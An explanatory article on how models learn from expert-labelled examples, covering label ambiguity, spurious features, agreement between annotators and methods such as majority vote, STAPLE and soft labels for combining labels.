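# Learning a rule from expert-labelled examples: ambiguous labels, spurious features and how to check what a model has learned

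## How does a model learn from examples labelled by experts?

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a computer program derives a rule from examples that come with their answers. *Natural Induction and Conceptual Clustering* (Michalski, Kaufman and colleagues, 2006) also calls it "learning from examples". For instance, a radiologist outlines the tumour on each of several thousand scans, a training procedure adjusts the program until its outlines come close to hers, and the hospital then runs the program on scans that nobody has outlined. The radiologist doesn't have to explain how she decides where a tumour ends, which would be difficult, but the program has only her outlined scans to learn from, and more than one rule can produce the same outlines.

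### Inputs, labels and loss

Each training example is a pair. The input, x, is whatever the program will receive in use, such as a scan. The label, y (many papers say "annotation"), is the answer an expert attaches to that one example: a class such as "malignant", a score, or an outline. The program itself is a model, a mathematical function f with adjustable numbers θ called parameters, of which a modern neural network has millions. A loss function ℓ turns the mismatch between the model's output and the label into a single number, which grows as the mismatch grows. Training searches for parameters that make the average loss over all n examples small:

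R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, so ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation. Developers train a neural network in small steps. At each step, the computer runs a batch of examples through the model and computes the loss. It then uses calculus to work out how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The developers stop when the loss stops falling, after many thousands of steps.

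They then try the model on a test set, labelled examples that they held back from training. A good test score shows that the model can predict the labels of new cases from the same source, but not how it predicts them.

### Training on outlines

Where the expert draws an outline, the label is a segmentation mask: a copy of the image grid with a 1 at every pixel inside the structure and a 0 at every pixel outside. For each pixel j the network outputs a probability pⱼ that the pixel lies inside. Pixel-wise cross-entropy scores every pixel separately and averages the results. The loss for one pixel is

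−[ yⱼ log pⱼ + (1 − yⱼ) log(1 − pⱼ) ]

If the expert marked the pixel as inside and the network gave that label a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If the network gave it a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3, so confident mistakes increase the loss far more than hesitant ones.

This average works poorly for small structures. If a tumour covers 100 of the 65,536 pixels in a 256 by 256 image, a network that labels every pixel "outside" is right about 99.8% of them but misses the whole tumour. The Dice coefficient avoids this problem by ignoring the background on which both masks agree. It is twice the overlap of the two masks divided by the sum of their sizes, and it runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical masks). The network that labels every pixel "outside" therefore scores 0. If the expert's mask covers 100 pixels, another network's covers 90, and 80 pixels lie in both,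 that network has missed 20 tumour pixels and added 10 healthy ones, and its Dice coefficient is 2 × 80 / (100 + 90) = 0.84.

Dice loss is one minus this coefficient, with the network's probabilities in place of whole pixels so that small changes in the parameters produce small changes in the loss:

1 − 2 Σⱼ pⱼyⱼ / ( Σⱼ pⱼ + Σⱼ yⱼ )

Developers often add the two losses together. Neither loss contains a term for why a pixel belongs inside. If one network follows the texture of the tissue and another follows brightness alone, but both produce the same probabilities on the training scans, their losses are equal and provide no basis for choosing between them. The two networks may still produce different results on a scan from a machine with a different brightness setting.

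### The intended rule, the labelling practice and the learned rule

People often speak of "the rule" that an expert teaches a model, and the phrase runs together things that can differ.

The intended rule is the one that the people who commissioned the labels want the model to follow. For example, a hospital might want every outline of a tumour to include tissue that the tumour has begun to invade. The labelling practice is how the experts actually label the scans, including the effects of their habits, training and fatigue. They might stop at the tumour's visible edge. The learned rule is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the trained model computes. Training brings the learned rule closer to the labelling practice on the training examples. The test labels usually come from the same experts, so the test score also compares the model with their practice, not with the rule the hospital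 intended.

Experts' slips or biases can make labels depart from the intended rule, which is called label noise. Label ambiguity occurs when competent experts can defend different labels for the same example, as with a tumour whose edge fades gradually into healthy tissue. More careful labelling removes noise but may not remove ambiguity. How often experts disagree varies a good deal by task.

A model can learn the wrong rule even when every label is correct. A core feature is a property of the input that the intended rule depends on, such as the shape of a lesion. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended rule. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 chest scans show a disease, and that radiographers at the hospital with the sicker patients tape a small metal marker to the skin. The marker appears on 480 of the diseased scans and 20 of the healthy ones.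 A model that uses only the marker classifies 960 of the 1,000 scans correctly. Relying on a spurious feature in this way is called shortcut learning. It works on the training data but fails where the feature no longer predicts the label.

An average accuracy of 96% hides the failure, so researchers split the examples into groups, each with one combination of label and spurious feature. This model is wrong on all 20 scans with disease and no marker, so its worst-group accuracy (the accuracy on the group where it does worst) is zero. If nobody has recorded which scans have the marker, researchers can use other checks. A counterfactual test compares the model's outputs on two inputs that differ only in the suspected feature, such as a scan with the marker and the same scan with the marker painted out. An attribution map is an image in which each part of the input is scored by how much it contributed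 to the output, and here it should highlight the corner with the marker.

### Why experts supply examples and not rules

These problems would not arise if experts could write down the intended rule. In the 1970s, builders of expert systems, programs that give advice from a stored body of rules, tried to get them to do so. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist and turned the answers into code. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, thought that no more than ten such systems were earning money. He agreed with the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum that the interview was the bottleneck. Tests at Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh suggested that this was because experts could put less of a skill into words the more complex it was. He observed that experts mostly train apprentices with a carefully graded series of examples. Encoding experts'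 knowledge directly was also usually very demanding of time and effort, according to Michalski and Chilausky (1999) in *Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples*, first published in 1980.

A small experiment shows how much a person's stated rules can differ from their own labelling. Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, asked business students to grade 100 invented lecturers, each described by four attributes such as teaching method and ability to raise interest. The students then wrote if-then rules to reproduce their grades. Most finished grading in under twenty minutes, but most needed more than an hour for the rules, and only 14 completed them to their own satisfaction. For each of the 14, the researchers trained a neural network on 70% of the grades and compared it with the student's rules on the other 30%. The mean squared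 error was 0.32 for the networks and 1.27 for the rules, and the network came closer for all 14 students. The students were not seasoned experts, and they had no chance to revise a first draft of their rules, as a knowledge engineer would have given them. Still, the rules did poorly at reproducing the students' own grades, not at meeting an outside standard of correctness.

### The soybean experiment

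The best-known comparison with real experts used PLANT/ds, an experimental expert system at the University of Illinois for diagnosing common soybean diseases. Michalski, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, describe each diseased plant using 41 descriptors, including the month, rainfall, leaf condition and seed size. They gave the system two rival sets of rules.

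Plant pathologists stated one set of rules themselves. Their rules separate significant symptoms, which carry 80% of the weight, from confirmatory ones, which carry 20%. For powdery mildew, the significant conditions are a date late in the season, abnormal leaves and mildew on the upper leaf surface, while low rainfall and a temperature of at least normal are confirmatory. A computer program induced the other set from a few hundred diagnoses by pathologists. It received the descriptors and the disease name for each case, but no information about which symptoms had mattered.

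To diagnose a plant, the system scores how well each disease's rule fits it, from 0 to 1. It lists the best fit first, then any diseases with close scores as alternatives. The two sets performed as follows on 340 cases.

| | Rules stated by pathologists | Rules induced from their diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Right disease put first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Right disease first or among the alternatives | 96.9% | 100% |
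| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of alternatives per case | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The pathologists' rules rarely left out the right disease, but they ranked it badly. The pathologists evidently knew which symptoms belonged to which disease but found it harder to express how to weigh similar diseases against each other.

The induced rules are accurate, then, but are they the rules that a pathologist would give? Here is the one for purple seed stain, a disease that discolours the seeds. The system should diagnose it if either of these descriptions fits:

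- normal plant stand, sufficient rainfall, minor severity, normal plant height, leaf spots without yellow halos, abnormal seeds, seed discoloration of type "p", and normal seed size; or
- normal leaves, abnormal seeds, and normal seed size.

The shorter description contains no condition on colour. Elsewhere in the same paper, Michalski, Davis and colleagues illustrate their notation by describing the disease as one would expect, with abnormal, purple seeds and occurrence in September or October. The longer description may not include colour either. The file description for Tan and Schlimmer's *Large Soybean Database* (1988), the public version of the data, lists only "absent" and "present" as values for seed discoloration, so the "p" may well stand for "present".

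The system combines the scores a and b of the two descriptions as a + b − ab, which equals 1 whenever either score is 1, so a perfect score on the shorter description is enough. A plant with healthy leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size therefore gets the highest possible score for purple seed stain, whatever colour the seeds are. This did no harm on the 340 cases, presumably because few other diseases in the collection damage the seeds without affecting their size or the leaves. The program only had to tell apart the diseases it was given. If an unfamiliar disease had left green blotches on normal-sized seeds and kept the leaves healthy, the program would have diagnosed purple seed stain, which no pathologist would do.

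### How much weight the soybean result can bear

Experts helped produce both sets of rules, so the comparison was less of a contest between people and machine than it appears from the percentages. Michie points out that an induction program needs a list of things worth measuring, and that only a specialist can supply it. Ben-David and Mandel add that the learner in the original soybean study also received prior knowledge drawn from experts. Any wrong rule the program learned could therefore use only features that people who knew the crop had approved. A segmentation network that takes in raw pixels can also learn rules based on features no expert has approved.

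A program can also score well on its training cases by memorising them, so it matters whether the 340 cases were new to it. The evidence that they were comes mostly from later users of the data. Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, examined the files in 1990 and 1991, and her notes are reported in *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992). According to the notes, the 1980 study trained on 290 cases and tested on 340 others; the 340 in the 1983 paper are very probably the same. Michie gives different figures: 83% for the stated rules and more than 99% for the induced ones, on 376 new cases. His case count matches the complete test file, which includes four rare diseases that the study left out. Michie says the pathologist reworked his own rules until they reached 93%, then gave up and adopted the machine's rules as his reference. The induced rules did better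 in both versions of the experiment, though by different margins. For the 1983 figures, the team chose the scoring formula and the minimum score for a diagnosis by experiment, separately for each set of rules. If those experiments used the 340 cases, the test was not fully independent.

Edwards also found faults in the stated rules that have little to do with whether experts can put their knowledge into words. The rule for rhizoctonia root rot required below-normal rainfall, but all ten cases in her file had above-normal rainfall, as did most of the cases in a second file that she obtained from Michalski's group. This looks like a mistake in writing the rule down. For phyllosticta leaf spot, the pathologists' rule required normal or higher rainfall, while the induced rule required normal or lower. Her file agreed with the induced rule but the second file agreed with the pathologists, and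 she could not settle which was correct. If the rainfall entries were wrong in both the training and test cases, the induced rule was scored as correct for reproducing a recording error. She also failed to reproduce the published results by hand, but this is weak evidence against them because her file differed from the original and contained impossible entries, such as 144 plants that had fallen over but had normal stems. Uhrik (1982), in *PLANT/ds Revisited*, found that the system handled incomplete data improperly with either set of rules.

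Rules learned from examples are not always more accurate than hand-built ones. In *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models versus "Hand Crafted" Expert Systems*, Ben-David and Frank compared an Israeli financial institution's hand-built expert system with 36 learned models on 390 of its consumer-loan cases. The expert system chose the right one of ten credit grades in 43.3% of cases and the best learned model in 48.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Seven models beat the expert system significantly when the grade was treated as a number to estimate, though the researchers considered the ten-class version the fairer test. They also remark that publications favour cases in which learning performs better. A stronger reason than accuracy for collecting examples is that experts can produce them quickly but often cannot state the rule.

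The soybean team also had the advantage that anyone could read what their program had learned. Michalski, Kaufman and colleagues later applied a related program to records of volcanic eruptions, to find out which eruptions kill people. One rule it learned selected eruptions south of 34 degrees north that had a radial fissure and a tsunami and had ended by 1889. The rule matched thirteen deadly eruptions and no harmless ones, but the date is hard to defend as part of an explanation. Scientists at the Smithsonian Institution read the rules and corrected those with spurious conditions. A radiologist can't do the same with a segmentation network, because its learned rule is spread over millions of parameters.

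## How closely do experts agree when they label the same case?

If a tumour fades into healthy tissue over twenty pixels, one radiologist might draw its edge where the fading starts and another where it ends. Both outlines will look exact to the pixel, but each is only one of several reasonable answers. To find out how often this happens, researchers have several people label the same cases independently and measure how closely the labels match.

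### Why labels differ

Experts sometimes disagree because the image lacks the information needed to settle the case. A shadow on a scan may be a tumour or a scar, and only a biopsy or an older scan would show which. Sometimes the instructions leave a choice open, such as whether to include the swollen tissue around a tumour. Experts also make mistakes, such as clicking the wrong class or missing a lesion at the end of a long session. Outlines can differ because a polygon made of twenty clicks follows curves less closely than a brush, or because some people habitually draw wide outlines to be safe. Some structures have no sharp edge, so even perfect information wouldn't produce a single correct outline.

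Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, sort such causes with a model borrowed from psychological testing and survey research. They write the error that annotator i makes on item j on occasion t as a sum:

εᵢⱼₜ = βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here βⱼ is the difficulty of the item, ρᵢ is the annotator's lasting tendency, and σᵢⱼₜ covers passing states such as fatigue. With only one label per example, it is impossible to tell whether the case was hard or the expert was careless. To separate the three terms, several annotators have to label the same items, and each has to label some items more than once.

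### Measuring agreement on classes

The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two experts give the same label. It flatters them, because two people who guessed would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement is pₒ, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each expert assigned labels at random but at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

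Suppose two experts label 100 images as positive or negative. They agree on 40 positives and 30 negatives, so observed agreement is 0.70. They disagree on the other 30, of which each expert calls 15 positive. Each expert therefore calls 55 images positive, so by chance they would both say "positive" 0.55 × 0.55 of the time and both say "negative" 0.45 × 0.45 of the time, for a total of 0.505. Kappa is the amount by which observed agreement exceeds chance, divided by the amount by which perfect agreement would exceed it. Here it is (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.39.

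The correction for chance agreement is larger when one class is rare. If two experts label 100 images, agree on 85 negatives and 5 positives, and disagree on the other 10, with each expert calling 5 of those positive, they agree on 90% of the images. Chance alone would give 82%, so kappa is only 0.44. High agreement on a rare disease may mostly reflect agreement on the healthy cases.

### Measuring agreement on outlines

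When experts draw outlines, researchers usually measure agreement by computing the Dice coefficient between the two experts' masks. The same disagreement about an edge lowers the coefficient much more for a small object than for a large one. Suppose one expert outlines a disc with a radius of 50 pixels and another draws the same disc 5 pixels wider all round. Their Dice coefficient is 2 × 50² / (50² + 55²) = 0.90. If the first expert's disc has a radius of 10 pixels and the second's is again 5 pixels wider all round, the coefficient is 2 × 10² / (10² + 15²) = 0.62.

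A lower average Dice score on one set of images may only mean that the objects are smaller. The Hausdorff distance, which is the furthest any point on either outline lies from the other, is 5 pixels for both pairs of discs, but a single stray point can make it large.

### Skin lesions

Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh (2025), in *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?*, assembled IMA++, which they believe is the largest public set of skin-lesion outlines (masks) by multiple annotators. It contains 2,394 magnified photographs and 5,111 masks by 15 annotators. It also records the tool used for each mask (hand-traced polygon, semi-automatic fill, or an automatic outline that a person accepted) and whether the reviewer was an expert or a novice. An image's agreement score is the average Dice overlap across all pairs of its masks. Because 2,130 images have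 only two masks, most scores come from a single pair.

Agreement was often high, with a score above 0.90 on 818 images, but on 23 images the masks didn't overlap at all. Masks by the same annotator agreed better than masks by different annotators, and agreement also tended to be higher when annotators shared a tool or a skill level.

Agreement was lower for malignant lesions (mean score 0.753) than for benign ones (0.791), and statistical tests on the whole distributions confirmed the difference. This is probably because malignant lesions more often have irregular, patchy edges. The gap is only about a sixth of the standard deviation, though, so the scores overlap heavily and disagreement over one lesion is weak evidence of cancer. The tests also did not adjust for tool or for lesion size, which affects Dice.

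Abhishek and colleagues then trained 13 neural networks to predict the agreement score from the photograph alone. The best, a small standard network called ResNet-18, was off by 0.108 on average. Its mean squared error was 0.026, compared with about 0.047 for guessing the average score every time, if the test images vary as much as the whole collection. On that assumption, the photograph accounts for a little under half of the variation in agreement. The disagreement therefore doesn't come only from random slips, which the photograph wouldn't predict.

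Attribution maps for ResNet-18 highlighted the lesions and their boundaries. This is some evidence that the network was not predicting agreement by recognising which clinic an image came from, and hence which tools the annotators there had used. Training networks to diagnose lesions and predict agreement at the same time also improved balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) by 4.2% on average over training them on diagnosis alone.

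### Tree crowns and murky water

Experts outside medicine also disagree this much. In *SelvaMask*, Duguay, Baudchon and colleagues (2026) had three expert annotators independently trace about 500 tree crowns in drone images of tropical forest in Panama, Brazil and Ecuador. Two annotators' crowns counted as the same tree if their overlap, divided by the total area the two crowns covered, passed a threshold. The score is the percentage of crowns in the two annotators' maps that were matched, averaged over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Pairs of annotators scored 58 to 73 for crowns above 100 square metres and 13 to 20 for crowns below 9 square metres.

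Geometry explains some of that drop, as with the discs. If one annotator drew every 9-square-metre crown as a circle and another drew each circle with a radius 30 centimetres larger, the overlap ratio would be 0.72, which passes five of the ten thresholds and gives a score of 50. The actual scores were far lower, so the experts must often have disagreed about where one small tree ended and the next began, or about whether there was a separate tree at all.

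The best model in the study agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. Duguay and colleagues conclude that its remaining errors are largely valid differences of interpretation, but that doesn't follow from the scores alone. A model could miss crowns that all three experts had marked, make up for it elsewhere, and get the same total score. Counting the model's errors on the crowns where all three experts agree would be a better test.

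In *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images*, Humblot-Renaux, Ismiroglou and Pedersen (2026) directly varied how much information was missing, using photographs of five underwater scenes, each in water of low, medium and high cloudiness. They took reference outlines from clear images of the same objects. Most of the 104 volunteers had no experience of such work, so the results show how people in general disagree and may not carry over to specialists.

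As expected, people missed more objects in cloudy water, and at medium cloudiness some outlined several bright patches of one rock as separate things. More surprisingly, they also disagreed a lot when the water was clear. Some filled in the hole of a mug's handle and others left it out. Of the 79 people who labelled a clear image, 12 outlined the LEGO board on which the objects stood, four included its small screws, and two outlined only the plastic sea creatures. The instructions deliberately avoided describing specific objects, so people who could see the same things made different choices about what to outline.

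The volunteers' confidence also didn't help much in finding the bad outlines. Their ratings, from 0 to 100% for each outline, correlated weakly with accuracy in clear and moderately cloudy water, and not at all in very cloudy water. The group that saw the cloudiest image first, with no idea what to expect, did worse on it than groups that had started with clear images, but was more confident (about 55% against 30%). Agreement between people was a better guide to accuracy than any one person's confidence, though it failed where nearly everyone missed the same object. High agreement among experts likewise shows that they follow the same practice, but that practice may include a mistake.

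### What instructions and tools change

If annotators disagree because they are answering different questions, clearer instructions should help. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, with 156 annotators from four professional labelling companies and 708 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The annotators outlined surgical instruments in 14,040 images, using one of three sets of instructions: a minimal text, a longer text with counterexamples and rare cases, or the longer text with example pictures.

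The longer text made no significant difference, although professional annotators had said in a survey that they expected it to. Adding pictures to it cut the number of severe errors, meaning outlines with a Dice coefficient of zero, by a median of 34% across the five groups of annotators. With pictures, the odds of a severe error were 0.37 times those with the minimal text. The pictures seem to have helped annotators learn what to look for, mostly in difficult images, but once an annotator had found the instrument, pictures didn't make the outline significantly more accurate. The instruments have hard metal edges, so the experiment doesn't show whether pictures would help experts agree more closely on the outline of a tumour without such an edge.

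Many users of medical data can't check what the annotators were told. Rädsch and colleagues found that 76% of recent competitions registered with MICCAI, the main society for medical image computing, reported no labelling instructions, even though its guideline asks for them. According to Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, a 2025 study by Bauchwitz and Cummings found that the annotation tool, the payment scheme and the complexity of the image all affected crowdsourced outlines.

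Annotators' tools and instructions can also affect their labels systematically. Zepf, Petersen and colleagues (2023) call this label style in *That Label's Got Style*. In a set of 100 skin images with three masks each, they distinguished between detailed outlines made with a semi-automatic fill, smooth outlines made by an automatic program, and coarse polygons that specialists had traced by hand. In a second set, of 651 single-cell images, annotators had followed instructions to draw either carefully or quickly and wide.

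The researchers trained segmentation networks to output a range of plausible masks, meant to reflect how experts differ. Networks trained on the mixture drew lesions and cells too large. One, a probabilistic U-Net, overshot the detailed skin outlines by an average of 6,019 pixels, or 9% of the image. It had learned where lesions end partly from the coarse polygons, whose shape reflected how someone had used a mouse rather than the lesions' actual edges.

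Giving the network a code for the style of each mask during training, and then requesting the detailed style when using it, reduced the average excess to 311 pixels. Training only on the detailed masks left the excess at 4,879 pixels, probably because so few images remained. With a second type of network, however, the style code did no better on skin images than training only on detailed masks (3,199 pixels against 3,142), and only 22 detailed skin masks were available for testing. The cell images gave stronger evidence for the style code, with the excess falling from 370 pixels to 43 for the probabilistic U-Net.

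This remedy works only if someone has recorded the style of every mask. Zepf and colleagues left the problem of unrecorded styles to later research. In 2024, Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh tried to discover styles using 454 skin images labelled by ten annotators. Their later IMA++ dataset records the annotator and tool for each mask, so researchers can now study style on a much larger scale.

### Telling an error from a legitimate difference

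Some disagreements are clearly errors. If two masks of the same lesion share no pixels, at least one must be wrong. For one such lesion in IMA++, ResNet-18 predicted an agreement of 0.635, and Abhishek and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the labels, not the prediction. Most disagreements are less clear, so treating them all as noise would discard defensible labels, and treating them all as legitimate would keep mistakes.

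*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) proposes having annotators review their own labels later. The task, natural language inference, was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs, chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them. They could give a pair more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations for each pair, including their own, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accepts their own explanation for it.

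In one pair, the premise was that newspaper preprints can cost as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second sentence was that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise includes no upper limit, and everyone later accepted their explanations. One chose entailment, which everyone later rejected, including that annotator. The fourth chose contradiction because the premise is in cents, not dollars. That annotator later rejected the explanation, but two of the other three accepted it. The method counts this label as an error, although a vote among the other annotators would have kept it.

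The annotators found their own errors in 188 of the 500 pairs. Agreement rose as labels were removed, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows for several annotators.

| Labels kept | Different labels per sentence pair | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those with an explanation its author still accepted | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those with an explanation most other annotators accepted | 1.28 | 0.69 |

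Agreement rises in the last row partly because removing unpopular labels is bound to increase it. A more informative result is that many pairs still had more than one label after the annotators had reviewed their own labels and withdrawn their mistakes.

An annotator's own later opinion may not be the right standard for judging their earlier labels. People can make the same mistake twice, or may abandon a reasonable view after reading three explanations for a different one, and some judge their earlier work more harshly than others do. Chew and colleagues analysed the same data under two standards and got opposite results. When they counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, the odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous pairs as on others. The odds were lower on ambiguous pairs, at 0.68 times those on the rest, when they counted only labels that annotators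 had themselves rejected.

The first result is partly circular, because the researchers measured ambiguity from the annotations, and pairs on which annotators disagree must contain departures from the consensus. But the reversal suggests that annotators stood by many of their supposed errors on ambiguous pairs. Under the second standard, errors depended much more on who had labelled a pair than on which pair it was. There were only four annotators, so one or two strict judges could account for this.

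Consistency is another clue, since random slips shouldn't form a pattern. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that the four annotators used the labels in different proportions and were "not interchangeable", and treats such variation as information worth modelling. But a stable habit can still be a mistake. Chew and colleagues describe two people who both consider sarcasm offensive, one of whom regularly fails to notice it. That person's labels are consistent but wrong by their own standard. Someone who notices the sarcasm and finds it harmless has made no mistake, and Chew and colleagues' model has a separate term for such personal readings.

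When a model is supposed to follow an intended rule, the people who commissioned the labels can settle some of these cases. If they decide that the hole in a mug's handle isn't part of the mug, labelling the hole as part of the mug is an error. If they have no answer, or the object has no sharp edge, several labels remain defensible.

Sorting the labels by hand is slow. In the VariErr study, 500 short items took each annotator about 26 hours in the first round and another 15 in the second. Weber-Genzel and colleagues therefore tested whether software could rank the labels by how likely they were to be errors. GPT-4, which also saw the explanations, reached an average precision of 31%, against 15% for a random order. Ranking the labels by how many of the four annotators had chosen them reached 41%, and ranking them by the other annotators' judgments of the explanations reached 47%. *EVADE*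 (2025) uses language models to write the explanations as well as judge them. To apply the original method to tumour outlines, a hospital would need its radiologists to return to every scan weeks later and judge each other's outlines. Weber-Genzel and colleagues caution that they have tried the method only on English sentences.

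## What does a model learn when its labellers disagree?

Eleven intensive-care consultants at the Queen Elizabeth University Hospital in Glasgow each graded the same 60 patient records from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable). Each record contained six values, including heart rate, blood pressure and doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (2023), Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues trained one classifier on each consultant's grades and ran all eleven on records from a hospital in Bern. The classifiers often graded the same patient differently. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.255 across pairs of classifiers and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48.

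The classifiers were random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees, and they relied on different variables. For a grade of A, the dose of noradrenaline mattered most in one forest and the patient's oxygen supply in another. Each forest seems to have learned its own consultant's rule, but 60 records are too few to be sure.

### What sixty records can show

Two of these forests can disagree because their consultants follow different rules, or because a consultant graded some records carelessly. They can also disagree because the training sets are so small that changing a handful of labels may change a forest a lot. One consultant gave an E to six of the 60 records and another gave it to only one, so the second consultant's forest had a single example of the sickest patients to learn from. Sylolypavan and colleagues list the small, unbalanced training set among the possible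 reasons why most of their classifiers performed poorly.

Repeat labelling would help separate these causes. Each consultant would grade the same 60 records again some weeks later, without seeing the first set of grades, and the researchers would train a forest on each set. They would then compute kappa between each consultant's two forests on the Bern patients. If kappa were near 0.3, careless grades and unstable training could account for most of the disagreement between consultants' forests. If it were near 0.8, the consultants would be teaching different rules.

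The researchers could more easily check this without new labels, by retraining each forest many times on random resamples of one consultant's 60 records and measuring how much its answers change. With more records, this instability should shrink while real differences between consultants remain. Sylolypavan and colleagues plan to include repeated items in later work. For *Enhancing efficiency in paediatric brain tumour segmentation* (2025), two radiologists did relabel cases, each outlining the same 20 patients' tumours at different times to provide a benchmark for the model.

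### Why the selective vote scored higher

Most developers want one model rather than eleven, so they have to combine the labels. Sylolypavan and colleagues trained a forest on the majority grade for each record, and it scored an F1 of 0.254 on the Bern data. They then restricted the vote to consultants whose grades a forest could predict well (F1 above 0.7) on records held out from its training. A forest trained on this vote scored 0.438. They conclude that developers should check whether each expert's labels are learnable before taking a vote.

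The scoring casts doubt on this conclusion. The Bern data had no A to E grades, so the researchers used 1,300 records from the hour before a patient left intensive care alive and 1,300 from the hour before a patient died there. They counted A as correct for the first group and E for the second, which made B, C and D wrong every time. The version of F1 they used equals plain accuracy when every record gets exactly one grade, so a program that answered A for every patient would have scored 0.5 and beaten both votes.

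A forest could therefore improve its score just by giving fewer middle grades. A second experiment in the same paper suggests that this explains much of the gap. The researchers averaged each patient's grades over five hours, with A as 1 and E as 5. The selective vote again did much better when only an average of exactly 1 counted as a discharge and only one above 4 as a death, but its lead was slight when anything up to 3 counted as a discharge and anything from 4 as a death. With these looser limits, the consultants whose labels were easier to learn tended to produce worse models (a correlation of −0.51), though eleven consultants are too few to establish a trend.

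Labels can also be easy to learn without being good. If a consultant gave everyone a B, a random forest could predict those grades perfectly.

### Majority vote

A majority vote assumes that each case has one right answer and that most experts find it. It works best when the experts' mistakes are independent. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If all three learned the same bad habit from the same teacher, voting won't correct the mistakes it causes.

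For outlines, software usually takes the vote pixel by pixel. Every expert counts equally, so two careless outlines overrule one careful one.

Combined labels also affect the test score. *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (2026) compares a language model's reading of radiology reports with the labels of two human raters. The model generally scored higher against the raters' consensus than against one rater chosen at random for each report, though the two scores were close for most variables. When a model is tested against a single expert, some of its apparent errors may therefore be the expert's mistakes.

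### STAPLE

STAPLE (simultaneous truth and performance level estimation), which Warfield and colleagues introduced in 2004, also assumes that one true mask exists, but gives more weight to experts who seem more reliable. Since nobody knows the true mask, it has to estimate the mask and the experts' reliability together. It describes expert i by two numbers. Sensitivity sᵢ is the probability that the expert marks a pixel as inside when it truly is inside, and specificity cᵢ is the probability that the expert marks it as outside when it truly is outside. The method is an example of expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two estimates:

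1. Start with a guess for every sᵢ and cᵢ, such as 0.9.
2. Expectation step: for each pixel j, compute the probability wⱼ that it is truly inside, given the experts' marks. Let π be the probability before seeing any marks. Multiply π by sᵢ for each expert who marked the pixel as inside and by 1 − sᵢ for each who marked it as outside, and call the result a. Multiply 1 − π by 1 − cᵢ for each "inside" and by cᵢ for each "outside", and call the result b. Then wⱼ = a / (a + b).
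3. Maximisation step: re-estimate the experts. The new sᵢ is the sum of wⱼ over the pixels that expert i marked as inside, divided by the sum of wⱼ over all pixels. The new cᵢ is the same calculation with 1 − wⱼ and the pixels marked as outside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle. The pixels with wⱼ above 0.5 form the combined mask.

Three experts label a pixel with π = 0.5. One expert, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, marks it as outside, and the other two, with values of 0.60, mark it as inside. Then a = 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.009, and b = 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.076. The probability that the pixel is inside is 0.009 / 0.085, or about 0.11, so STAPLE labels it as outside, against the majority.

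A four-pixel image with w values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 illustrates the maximisation step. An expert who marked the first and third pixels as inside gets a new sensitivity of (0.9 + 0.2) / 2.0 = 0.55. That expert will have little influence in the next round.

STAPLE estimates each expert's reliability only from how well they match the current combined mask. If two of three radiologists habitually draw outlines too wide, the combined mask will probably be too wide as well, and STAPLE will give the careful third radiologist a low sensitivity. STAPLE also assumes that the experts' errors are independent and that each expert's reliability is the same at every pixel, although most people are better at sharp edges than at faint ones.

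### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the split between experts. If 60% of them call a lesion malignant, the label is 0.6 for malignant and 0.4 for benign. Training uses the same cross-entropy as before. When the model gives malignancy a probability of q, the loss is

L(q) = −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

Suppose 60% of labellers choose one of two labels, and the model gives that label probability q. The average cross-entropy loss is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q). Its slope is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.6, where the loss is 0.67. The loss rises to 0.98 at q = 0.9 and 1.85 at q = 0.99, so training pushes an overconfident model's q back towards 0.6.

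A majority vote turns the same split into a label of 1, and the loss becomes −log q. The loss falls from 0.51 at q = 0.6 to 0.11 at q = 0.9 and keeps falling as q approaches 1. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty on a case the experts disagreed on.

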